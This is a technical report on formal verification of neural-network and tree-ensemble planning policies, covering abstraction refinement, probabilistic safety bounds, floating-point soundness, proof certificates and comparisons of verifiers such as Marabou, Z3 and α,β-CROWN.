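|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks, cost-aware, 16 neurons | 2 | 169 s | 8 s |
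| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring, 16 neurons | 2 | 281 s | 17 s |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware, 16 neurons | 4 | 8,039 s | 811 s |
| Transport, 16 neurons | 1 | 1.3 s | 246 s |
| Transport, 32 neurons | 1 | 64 s | 1,500 s |
| Transport, 64 neurons | 1 | 1.4 s | 16 s |

No violation is more than four moves long, so the table doesn't show how either tool would handle an accident that takes thirty moves to develop. nuXmv's own predicate abstraction finished on none of the 27 policies. It also refines its predicates automatically, but it treats the network as an ordinary, very complicated guard. Refinement without a solver for neural networks therefore appears to be of little use here.

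### Predicates for the variables that matter

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable in which the two states differ, even if the variable doesn't affect the decision. In the running example, x is the network's only input. If the states also differed in a cost counter, the loop would add an unnecessary predicate on the counter.

Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to avoid such predicates in a 2023 workshop paper. They adapted VeriX, a method that explains a network's decision by finding the inputs that the decision depends on. Suppose the policy chooses the required action in the witness w but not in the state s. A set of variables is irrelevant if the decision stays the same when they move a fraction ε of the way from w towards s, in any combination, while the other variables keep their values from w. The algorithm takes the variables one at a time, starting with those the network's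 outputs are least sensitive to, and uses Marabou to check whether each can join the irrelevant set. Only the remaining, relevant variables receive predicates.

The result depends on ε. If ε is very small, no change is large enough to affect the decision, so every variable is irrelevant. The researchers therefore use binary search to find the smallest ε, to within 0.05, at which at least one variable is relevant. The extra Marabou queries took negligible time compared with the rest of the verification.

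Of the 18 problems, 16 were solved by at least one configuration. Configurations based on relevance had the lowest average time on seven of these, configurations that split on all variables had it on five, a simple baseline that split only on the most sensitive variable had it on three, and random selection had it on one. Using relevance cut the average time from about 13,000 seconds to 4,200 for one 8-block policy, but raised it from 1,400 to 10,000 for a 4-block policy.

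As intended, each refinement due to the policy added fewer predicates, but the loop then needed more such refinements and more predicates about the system. For one of the 8-puzzle policies, the average number of rounds rose from 72 to 88, while the final number of predicates hardly changed (126 and 128). Given the variation between random seeds described earlier, the rankings on single problems mean little. One 8-block policy that had been undecided in the main experiments was proved safe in some of these runs.

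The placement of the boundary made a somewhat clearer difference. Splitting at the witness worked better overall than splitting halfway between the states or at a point based on ε.

### Policies that choose only among possible actions

The policies in these experiments may choose an impossible action, which ends the execution. In 2024, Vinzent and Hoffmann added an applicability filter that prevents this, but it puts extra disjunctions in every transition test. They keep the encoding small by giving each operator its own disjunction and dropping the parts that the groups' bounds already decide.

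Vinzent and Hoffmann also change how Marabou stores disjunctions. A disjunction in Marabou can contain only bounds on single variables, so Marabou replaces a constraint such as x + y ≥ 5 with a bound on a new variable and adds an equation that sets this variable equal to x + y. If another disjunction contains x + y ≥ 2, Marabou would normally create a second variable for the same sum. With the change, both constraints use the same variable. This is especially relevant when each operator has its own disjunction, because the comparison of the same two outputs appears in all of them.

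The times below are in seconds, for networks with 16 neurons per layer unless stated otherwise. A dash means the run exceeded 12 hours or 4 GB.

| Policy | Filter, basic encoding | Filter, improved encoding | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring | 8,550 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 41,459 | 40 | 27 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring | – | 22,756 | 98 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring, 32 neurons | – | 12,263 | 15,789 |

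The improvements made verification up to about a thousand times faster and raised the number of decided policies from 7 to 18 out of 27. Separate disjunctions for each operator helped most and were enough by themselves to decide 17 policies. Sharing variables made little difference. Without the filter, the tool decided 19 policies, so Vinzent and Hoffmann describe performance as close with and without it. That is fair for the total, but in Blocksworld the tool decided four fewer policies with the filter, and the 6-block policy in the table took more than six hours instead of a minute and a half.

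In the 8-puzzle, the cost-ignoring policy with 32 neurons per layer was safe without the filter and unsafe with it. Without the filter, it avoided the forbidden positions only because it chose an impossible move and stalled. All six 8-puzzle policies are unsafe once they have to choose a possible move, including the one with 64 neurons, for which the 2023 paper also reports a safety proof.

These policies were trained without a filter, so the result doesn't show how a policy trained with one would behave. But the two earlier proofs matter much less than they seemed to, because Jain and colleagues later observed that none of the 8-puzzle policies ever reaches its goal. They dropped the domain from their experiments.

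The 2024 version also stops an execution when it reaches the goal, since what happens afterwards is irrelevant in practice. It does this by adding "the goal has not been reached" to the unsafety condition and to every guard. This refinement did not change any verdict or significantly increase the running time.

### Tree ensembles in place of networks

In 2024, Jain and colleagues used the same loop for their tree-ensemble policies, with Veritas instead of Marabou. Each decision tree in the ensemble compares one variable after another with fixed thresholds, then outputs a number that counts towards an action's score.

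Veritas treats a transition test as an optimisation problem. It maximises the difference between the required action's score and the highest competing score, within given bounds on the variables. If the maximum is positive, the policy chooses the action somewhere within those bounds. The extra trees that encode linear constraints also implement the applicability filter by penalising impossible actions. Veritas was at least ten times as fast as Gurobi or Z3 on all but the smallest Blocksworld problems, where Gurobi was competitive.

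The trees learned by imitating neural policies. In simulations on the problems with integer variables, each tree chose the same action as the neural policy it imitated in nearly every state, and usually reached the goal as often. The exception was Beluga, where good policies were sometimes hard to learn. Beluga is a new benchmark based on a logistics problem at Airbus, in which a factory has to store aircraft parts in a limited number of racks.

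Tree policies were almost always faster to verify than their teacher networks, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases the tool proved the trees safe, sometimes within seconds, while verification of the network timed out after 12 hours. The model checker nuXmv also did much better on trees than on networks and beat the refinement loop in some domains, so its earlier failures were probably due more to the networks than to the planning problems.

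Jain and colleagues also verified policies for Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with real-valued sensor readings. Previous work had checked only whether the robot would drive forward with a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues checked whether it ever drives into a wall that starts K steps away. Their model simplifies the physics by allowing more outcomes for each action than can occur. A safety proof therefore also holds for the real robot, but an unsafe path in the model may be impossible in practice.

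The time to prove safety stayed constant as K increased for a network that was safe in the earlier check, but grew with K for an unsafe one. The trees that imitated the unsafe network were nevertheless safe, because they turned in the last step before the wall instead of driving on. The researchers call this a coincidence of training. It also shows that a proof about the trees is not a proof about the network they imitate, even if the two agree almost everywhere, so someone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the trees.

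### Bounding the probability of an unsafe state

None of these verdicts distinguishes a one-in-a-million accident from a certain one. The probabilistic extension that Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann published in March 2026 takes the likelihood of an accident into account.

The tool bounds the probability that the policy ever reaches an unsafe state, in the worst case over all start states and with no limit on the length of the execution. The model may leave some choices between operators open without giving probabilities for them, and the bound covers the worst way of resolving these choices. A user can set a maximum acceptable probability and check whether the policy stays below it, or have the tool narrow down an interval that contains the true worst-case probability.

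The abstraction gives the upper end of this interval because it includes every move the policy can make, so its worst-case probability is at least as high as the real one. Building it takes little more time than before. The lower end comes from unsafe paths that the policy actually follows, and finding them is the hard part.

When a safety claim limits the probability of failure, one unsafe path is usually not enough to refute it. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the abstraction contains two unsafe paths from the same start group, each with probability 0.3. Their total of 0.6 exceeds the limit. But if one path starts only from x = 0 and the other only from x = 1, the real probability from either state may be 0.3. So a set of paths can be spurious even if each path in it is real, just as a single path can be spurious because the system or the policy can't follow it. A spurious set can also result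 from the system alone or from the policy's decisions, so there are four sources of spuriousness instead of two.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann first ignore the policy when they look for the start state with the highest total path probability. They turn each path into an optional constraint weighted by its probability, and Z3 solves a MaxSMT problem to find the start state that satisfies the greatest total weight. The exact check would add the policy's decisions to this problem, but solvers for neural networks have limited support for such problems.

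They therefore use an approximation. They take the best set of paths that Z3 found without the policy and use Marabou to check whether there is a single start state from which the policy can follow all of them. If there is, the violation is real. Otherwise, the loop refines the abstraction, even though a smaller set might have been enough. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and three paths each have probability 0.3, two are enough to exceed it, but the check fails if the policy can't also follow the third. The approximation never produces a false "unsafe" verdict. It can delay a true one, but the loop still ends with a correct answer because, as before, each refinement separates at least two states.

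The experiments used modified benchmarks in which chance affects safety directly. Blocks can drop onto the table, tiles can slip into a forbidden position, and a truck with more than one package can lose one. The tool tried to narrow each interval to a width of 0.05 within 12 hours and 4 GB, and managed it for 16 of 32 problems:

| Outcome | Problems | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, upper bound below 1 | 6 | from [0.17, 0.19] to [0.37, 0.41] |
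| Finished, upper bound of 1 | 10 | lower bound of 0.95 or more |
| Unfinished, narrower than 0.3 | 5 | for example [0.34, 0.42] |
| Unfinished, wider | 11 | ten of them [0.1, 1] |

In ten of the finished cases, the policy is almost certain to fail in the worst case. For these, the tool could stop as soon as it had found enough real unsafe paths, because 1 is a trivial upper bound on the probability of failure. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound below 1, which the tool found for only nine problems, including three unfinished ones. Eight of the nine have four blocks, and the other has six. The tool found no such bound for Transport, where the intervals never became narrower than [0.1, 1].

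Checking a fixed limit can be faster than searching for an interval. For one 4-block policy, confirming that the probability is at most 0.5 took 399 seconds, compared with 1,145 seconds during the interval search. On most other problems, the difference was small.

Five established probabilistic model checkers did far worse, although none is designed for neural networks. Their only success across all configurations and problems was Storm's on a 6-block policy. It took 180 seconds, more than twice as long as the new tool.

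Analyzing path sets is often the new tool's main bottleneck. On eight problems, it had to collect more than 10,000 abstract paths before their total probability exceeded the limit, and six of those runs did not finish. The applicability filter makes this worse because it tends to produce many low-probability paths. Nine of the 13 problems with the filter remained unfinished.

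## What a verdict guarantees

When a tool reports that a policy is safe, the report can be a claim about any of four things:

- **the constraints as written**: no values satisfy the formulas the solver received
- **the ideal network**: the trained weights, with every sum computed in exact real arithmetic
- **the executed network**: the program that runs the policy and rounds its intermediate results
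- **the real system**: the truck, robot or aircraft that the guards and updates describe

| Claim | Z3 | Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints as written | decides them in exact arithmetic | decides them in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors are possible |
| Ideal network | yes, if the encoding is correct | yes, if the encoding and the arithmetic are correct |
| Executed network | no | no |
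| Real system | only as far as the guards and updates are accurate | the same |

Even the constraints can fail to match the ideal network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verifiers usually check a copy of the network in the ONNX format, and that the conversion is largely manual and unverified. The policies here use only weighted sums and ReLUs, so less can go wrong than with an image classifier. But if the deployed program rescales the network's inputs and the query omits this step, the solver analyses a different policy from the deployed one.

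### Fractions and floating-point numbers

Z3 computes with exact fractions. Marabou uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it must round many results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) notes that SMT solvers could in principle reason exactly about networks, but that those used for this purpose give up exactness for speed.

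A small example shows how rounding can make a solver miss a solution. Let x be an integer from 1 to 3, and let a policy have the outputs

n_a = 0.008 and n_b = ReLU(0.006x + 1) − 1.

The neuron is always active, so n_b = 0.006x. The policy chooses a at x = 1, where n_b is 0.006, and b at x = 2 and x = 3. Now suppose a solver keeps only three significant digits and uses interval propagation to find the smallest possible n_b:

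| Quantity | True lower bound | Computed lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006x + 1 | 1.006 | 1.01 |
| n_b | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The policy can choose a only if n_b is at most 0.008. The computed bound rules this out, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" even though x = 1 is a solution.

Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so the errors in practice are far smaller. But simplex repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another, so errors can build up. A verifier can prevent rounding from producing false bounds by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, 1.006 would become 1.00 and the bound on n_b would be 0, which is weaker but correct. Jia and Rinard found that some incomplete verifiers did this, but most did not.

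### What a wrong answer does to the combination

A wrong "satisfiable" from Marabou does little harm, because either Z3 then runs the exact test and corrects the error, or the abstraction gets an extra transition.

A wrong "unsatisfiable" from Marabou is dangerous because the relaxed test runs first, and the exact test runs only if the relaxed test doesn't return "unsatisfiable". In the example, Z3 would find x = 1 at once, but it never receives the query. The transition is then missing from the abstraction, and if every path to an unsafe state depends on that transition, the tool reports an unsafe policy as safe.

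A wrong "unsatisfiable" can also cause further errors. In a selection test, it removes every operator with that label. When no transition is found between two groups, the refinement loop rules out transitions between their parts, so the mistake persists in every finer abstraction. In branch and bound, one wrong "unsatisfiable" can discard the branch that contains the solution. The configurations that combine the solvers are therefore exact only if all of Marabou's "unsatisfiable" answers are correct. Using Z3 alone avoids this dependence, but it was far too slow.

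"Unsafe" verdicts from the 2023 refinement loop don't have this problem, because the loop confirms each violation by running the network instead of relying on Marabou's result.

Running the network is also the way to check a single witness. Floating-point numbers represent small integers exactly, so a state such as x = 2 causes no rounding error on input. If Marabou returns 1.9999999, the tool can try 2 instead.

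A verdict can be less clear-cut when two of the network's outputs are nearly equal. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, changed its rules for such cases in 2026. Organisers had previously accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A counterexample's input must now meet its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the outputs miss their constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a tool that answered "unsatisfiable".

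### How often verifiers are wrong

Running the network can't confirm an "unsatisfiable" answer, so a wrong one can go unnoticed for a long time. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proving every property in a set of image-classification problems, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts this case and offers a way to find such errors. Its 26 networks were trained to misclassify certain chosen inputs while classifying nearby inputs correctly. The benchmark has 206 of these planted counterexamples. Standard search methods fail to find them, so a verifier has to rely on its verification procedure. If it claims to have proved a property that one of the counterexamples violates, the claim is false.

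It exposed errors in three well-known verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a library that handled one type of layer incorrectly. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, all for networks with tanh activations or a transformer architecture. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to an external optimiser, Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version gave no false proofs, though it didn't support the transformer networks. At least one of these errors was an ordinary programming mistake, which exact arithmetic would not have prevented.

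No verifier gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks, which are closest to the policies in this report. This is weak evidence that Marabou's proofs are correct, because it found none of the 31 counterexamples in those networks within the 100-second limit and so gave no verdict on those cases.

The competition has since adopted tests of this kind. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in the SoundnessBench set had a counterexample, so an "unsatisfiable" answer probably meant a bug. Another set, SAT ReLU, consists of ReLU networks built from 100 random 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known. Half of the formulas are satisfiable.

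In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result in the main track. Their counts ranged from one for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems, to 955 for Agate, an early prototype. The counts include missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many safety proofs were false. Marabou did not take part, so there is no comparable figure for its current version.

### Proof certificates

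A user can request a proof from the solver instead of trusting its verdict. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this option to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Their method uses Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear equations has no solution within given bounds, then some weighted sum of the equations directly contradicts those bounds, and the list of weights serves as the proof.

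Take the running example and ask whether the policy can choose a in the group {2, 3}. Since x is at least 2, the first neuron is active and u₁ = 2x − 3. Choosing a requires n_b ≤ 1/2. The two relevant equations are

u₁ − 2x + 3 = 0
n_b − u₁ − u₂ = 0.

With a weight of 1 each, the equations sum to n_b − 2x − u₂ + 3 = 0. Since n_b is at most 0.5, x is at least 2 and u₂ is at least 0, the left side is at most 0.5 − 4 − 0 + 3 = −0.5 and can't equal 0. Checking this takes one addition and one comparison, with no search.

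The weights don't have to be precise. If a rounding error changed the second weight to 0.9, the left side of the sum would still be at most −0.25 (using u₁ ≤ 3), and the proof would still hold. Any weighted sum of valid equations is also valid, so as long as the checker computes exactly, wrong weights can make a proof fail but can't make a false proof pass.

#### Proofs with case splits

A network with undecided ReLUs needs a tree of such proofs. Each time Marabou splits on a neuron, the tree branches into an active and an inactive case, and each leaf gets its own list of weights. The earlier toy query, whether f can reach 0.6, needed one split, on the first neuron, so its tree has two leaves.

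Some bounds follow from the ReLU itself rather than from an equation. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its weighted sum is also at most 5. Marabou records each of these bounds in the proof as a lemma, with the rule that justifies it. For bounds that follow from equations, Marabou stores only two lists of weights per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. It updates these lists during the search, which avoids storing a separate proof for each of thousands of intermediate bounds.

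The checker then goes through the tree and confirms that the root contains the original query, that every split covers both cases of a ReLU, that every lemma follows a permitted rule, and that the weights at every leaf produce a contradiction.

#### Cost and reliability

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 unsatisfiable ACAS Xu queries. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than solving the queries. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and only 77 of these, from 16 queries, failed the check. The researchers gave each failed leaf to cvc5, a general SMT solver, which proved all 77 unsatisfiable in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's verdicts on those 16 queries were still correct.

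Vinzent and colleagues pass a query to Z3 when Marabou returns "satisfiable", whereas Isac and colleagues use an exact solver to repair Marabou's "unsatisfiable" results. A policy verifier could do both, and Z3 would then need to solve only the few leaves that failed. The first two studies of policy predicate abstraction cite the 2019 version of Marabou, which could not yet produce proofs.

Proofs can also be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues explain that no method is likely to avoid this entirely, because if every unsatisfiable query had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

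Marabou's proof-production option doesn't cover everything the solver does. In the 2022 tests, the researchers switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. They left preprocessing on, but the proofs do not cover it, so an error there would go undetected. Wu and colleagues report that proof production in version 2.0 still works with only some of the solver's features, not including parallel solving. Users who want a certificate therefore have to give up some speed.

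#### Who checks the checker

Marabou's built-in checker is itself a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. It avoids division, which makes it more stable, but it can still make rounding errors.

A stricter alternative is a checker that comes with its own correctness proof. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) was a first step, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents such a checker. The 2024 paper uses Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, to prove that if the checker's core accepts a contradiction, the query is unsatisfiable. The checker is slower than Marabou's own checker because it computes exactly.

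Two proposals from December 2025 would make exact checking independent of any particular solver. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), solvers export their weights as fractions, and a separate program checks them. The paper also shows that a contradiction in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 non-zero weights. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one contradiction grows linearly with the size of the constraints and the fractions. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to eventually require proofs for all "unsatisfiable" answers.

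A certificate for a whole policy would also need a proof for every transition that Marabou or Z3 ruled out, and evidence that the tool had not skipped any possible transition.

### The network as it runs

Even a perfect certificate applies only to the ideal network, computed in exact arithmetic. In the three-digit example, Z3 correctly finds that the policy chooses a at x = 1. But if the policy runs on a device that also keeps three digits, it computes n_b = 0.01 and chooses b, which happens to match the three-digit solver's wrong answer. On a device that keeps four digits, the policy chooses a again.

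Jia and Rinard demonstrated the problem on image classifiers by finding inputs that a deployed network misclassified even though a complete verifier had declared such inputs impossible. Different implementations of the same network also produced slightly different outputs, so one could misclassify an input that another classified correctly. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier computed. Such networks matter most to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because it passed verification.

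For a policy with integer state variables, rounding can change a decision only in states where two outputs are almost equal. An attacker can't find such a state by adjusting the input by a millionth, as they could with an image. But a system with billions of states may well contain such states by chance.

One response is to verify the program that runs the network instead of its mathematical description. This requires knowing the exact order of operations, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can give different results in floating-point arithmetic. ONNX does not specify that order. Verifying these programs is also difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 problems. With the standard settings, ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved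 371 but raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo declared ten incorrect programs correct.

A more practical remedy is the margin described earlier for quantized networks. It weakens the condition for choosing a to n_a ≥ n_b − 2e, where e is a proven bound on the rounding error of each output. For a sum of 64 products in single precision, standard error analysis limits the rounding error to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. Errors from earlier layers have to be added to that limit. The guarantee depends on e being a correct bound, so choosing e by trial and error would not be enough.

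### Ties

The margin also covers ties between outputs, which the standard strict encoding misses. Jia and Rinard assume that ties don't occur, while Zhou and colleagues count them as violations.

When several actions tie for the highest score, many programs pick the first one in the list. Z3 can represent this rule exactly by requiring action a's score to be strictly greater (>) than the scores of the actions before it and at least equal (≥) to the scores of those after it. Marabou has to use ≥ for both.

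Ties may be more common in the executed network than in the ideal one. Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so two outputs in that range that differ by less can round to the same value. Two actions can also tie across a whole region if they have the same bias and every neuron in the last hidden layer outputs zero there, because each action's output is then its bias.

### The model and the real system

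Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between a program's own data and the real-valued vectors that a network verifier works with. Relaxing a yes-or-no input to the interval from 0 to 1 creates part of this gap, and the exact test removes that part.

A verdict also depends on how the system around the network is modeled, because neither solver can check whether the model's guards and updates match reality. In the simplified Racetrack model, for example, a policy that drives through a wall in a single fast move counts as safe, even if the solver makes no errors.

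The encoding also sets each network input equal to the true value of its state variable, so a proof assumes perfect sensors. If a position sensor can be off by one cell, the query should allow the input to differ from the actual position by up to one cell. The guard and the update would still use the actual position. The looser constraint makes proofs harder to find, but a successful proof also covers the sensor error.

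## Other exact verifiers and the size of network they handle

Tools other than Z3 and Marabou can also run transition tests. Mixed-integer linear programming can represent the integer state variables and the activation cases in a single model, so it could run the exact test by itself. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which compute bounds on GPUs, treat inputs as real numbers and could replace Marabou in the relaxed test.

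### Integers and activation cases in one model

The domains, groups, guard, update and weighted sums of a transition test are already linear constraints, so a mixed-integer linear program can include them as they stand. Only the ReLUs need rewriting. Take a neuron with weighted sum h and output z, and suppose that h has a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero. The encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

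- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ h
- z ≤ u·d
- z ≤ h − l·(1 − d)

If d is 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ h. Together with z ≥ h this gives z = h, and z ≥ 0 then rules out a negative h, so the neuron is active. If d is 0, the third constraint and z ≥ 0 force z = 0, and z ≥ h rules out a positive h, so the neuron is inactive. A neuron needs no d if its bounds already show whether it is active or inactive.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) explains that letting each d take any value between 0 and 1 leaves an ordinary linear program. The pairs of h and z that it allows form exactly the triangle that Marabou uses. Looser bounds on h make this triangle larger and the approximation less accurate. If the solver only knows that h is between −100 and 100, for example, the triangle has an area of 5,000.

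The solver then branches on any variable that should be an integer but has a fractional value, whether it is a d or a state variable. In the running example, the query asks whether u₁ + u₂ can be at most 1/2 for an integer x from 0 to 3. Since u₁ ≥ 2x − 3 and u₂ ≥ 3 − 2x, the relaxed constraints put x between 1.25 and 1.75, and the solver branches on x. Both branches fail, because u₂ is at least 1 when x ≤ 1 and u₁ is at least 1 when x ≥ 2, so the solver never has to split on a neuron's case. Branch and bound around Marabou needed three calls to get the same answer.

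The integers in such a model are slightly less exact than Z3's because these solvers generally use floating-point numbers and accept values close enough to an integer. Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁵, so if u is 1,000, a d of 0.00001 lets an inactive neuron output 0.01 instead of 0. This error only adds solutions, and running the network on the witness exposes it. Rounding errors elsewhere in the computation can still cause the solver to miss a solution, as they can in Marabou.

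Scale is the bigger concern. Zhou, Brix and colleagues wanted a mixed-integer solver only to produce inequalities that would speed up another verifier, and they report that on large networks the solver may run out of time before returning any.

The two kinds of solver also overlap. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), Marabou used some processors to solve a mixed-integer encoding with Gurobi and the others to run its own search. In principle, declaring the state variables as integers in that encoding would make it an exact test. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) already uses mixed-integer programs to build a different kind of abstraction, by bounding the probability that a randomised policy picks each action for each group of states.

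### Bounds on graphics processors

α,β-CROWN avoids linear programs where it can. Like DeepPoly, it substitutes linear bounds backwards through the layers, until a single linear function of the inputs bounds the quantity in question from below. The minimum of a linear function over a box takes no search. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, write out the rule: use the lower end of an input's range if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative.

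For the group {2, 3} in the running example, n_b − n_a = 2x − 3.5. The coefficient of x is positive, so the difference is smallest at x = 2, where it is 0.5. The policy therefore can't choose a in this group.

In a real network, nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of subproblems at once. Linear programming solvers typically run on the main processor, and Li and colleagues argue that passing subproblems back and forth between the two processors would cancel the advantage. The α in the tool's name stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool tunes to raise the bound. The β stands for parameters that add the constraints from case splits to the same calculation.

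When the bound is too low for a proof, the verifier has to split, and much recent work is about how to choose the splits. Li and colleagues look at the point where the relaxed network violates the property and split on a neuron whose relaxation is badly wrong there. In their example, one neuron's weighted sum ranges from −4 to 4 and another's from −2 to 18. At the point of violation, the first neuron's upper line is too high by 2 and the second's by only 1, so the first is the better choice by this measure, even though its range is narrower.

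In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that bounds seldom get worse as the splits go deeper. Their method therefore splits on several neurons at once and skips most of the intermediate steps, which reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on image-classification problems.

The verifier can also carry information between branches, much as Z3 does with learned clauses. If it proves that neurons 1 and 3 can't both be inactive, then d₁ + d₃ ≥ 1 holds in every other branch. Zhou, Brix and colleagues added such inequalities to α,β-CROWN.

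None of this restricts x to integers. However, α,β-CROWN can split input ranges as well as neurons, and a modified version could round the ends of each new range inwards to integers. Splitting 0 to 3 at 1.5 would then give the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, which still contain every state. In both ranges n_b − n_a is at least 0.5, so the search would end there with the exact answer.

### What the competitions show

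The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives the best picture of how these tools compare, although its problems are not transition tests.

| Year | Tools ranked | First three places | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou | third |
| 2025 | 7 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT | did not enter |
| 2026 | 13 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT | did not enter |

Marabou placed third in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) on a machine without a graphics processor. It has not competed since, so these results do not show its current rank. Development has continued, and Shmuel and Katz, for example, added joint bounds in 2026.

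In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track and solved 94% of the 3,373 problems. Vibecheck scored 2,279 points and solved 3,108 problems, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect answer from it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A wrong "unsatisfiable" is the dangerous error in a transition test, so a verifier's record of incorrect results matters as much as its speed. In 2026, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results and nnenum had 58, while α,β-CROWN had one. In 2025, the counts depended on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports 5 incorrect results for NeuralSAT with no tolerance and 17 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because the looser rule accepts more counterexamples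 against its proofs. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. SobolBox had the highest count that year, 437 under the looser rule, but it samples inputs and its "unsatisfiable" answers are not presented as proofs.

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from a few hundred parameters (weights and biases) to the 138 million of VGG16, an image classifier. Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a property is to check, because the size of the input region also matters. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel vary. The networks in a set of control problems called cersyve have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but each property must hold over the entire state space. Transition tests in a coarse abstraction are closer to the cersyve problems, because they also cover large input regions.

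Even α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, fails to decide some properties of networks much smaller than VGG16. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the new benchmarks, ran it on 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it left 2,994 undecided.

### Three solvers on reinforcement-learning policies

The most relevant comparison is *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026), which runs Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN on three kinds of policy: Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video; CMARS, which allocates radio capacity; and Aurora, which controls the sending rate of a network connection. Each query contains two copies of the policy with slightly different inputs and checks whether their decisions can differ too much or in the wrong direction.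 The inputs are real numbers that can vary over most or all of their operating range, and each query had a 600-second time limit.

For policies with discrete actions, the researchers run a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions, which fixes each copy's choice in advance. A transition test fixes the action in the same way.

No solver was best throughout:

- On the CMARS policies with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, only Gurobi answered every query.
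- With a third hidden layer and 15 actions, Gurobi began to time out, and Marabou found up to 30% more violations. With 30 actions, α,β-CROWN finished every query.
- On Aurora, all three solvers proved all three properties when each input covered 70% of its range. At 100%, only Gurobi gave answers, and it found a violation of every property.
- Marabou could not read the Pensieve networks, which process parts of the input separately. On the larger of the two, only one of the remaining solvers settled about 60% of the queries that were settled at all.

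For most CMARS policies, α,β-CROWN proved more queries safe, while Marabou found more violations. In one violation, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 raised an allocation from 3 units to 29.

Network size also mattered. The two Pensieve policies have 103,174 and 27,142 parameters and earned nearly the same reward in training, but the smaller one had about 45% fewer undecided queries. Zangooei and colleagues name only an Intel server processor as their hardware. If α,β-CROWN ran without a graphics processor, the comparison understates its speed.

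### Keeping or replacing Z3 and Marabou

The case for replacing Marabou is strongest in the relaxed test. All the transition tests for a policy share one network, so a graphics processor could bound many of them in one batch. Marzari and colleagues note that some bound-propagation methods are complete only with exhaustive branching or a linear programming solver, but the replacement doesn't have to be complete, because any query it leaves undecided can go on to the exact test.

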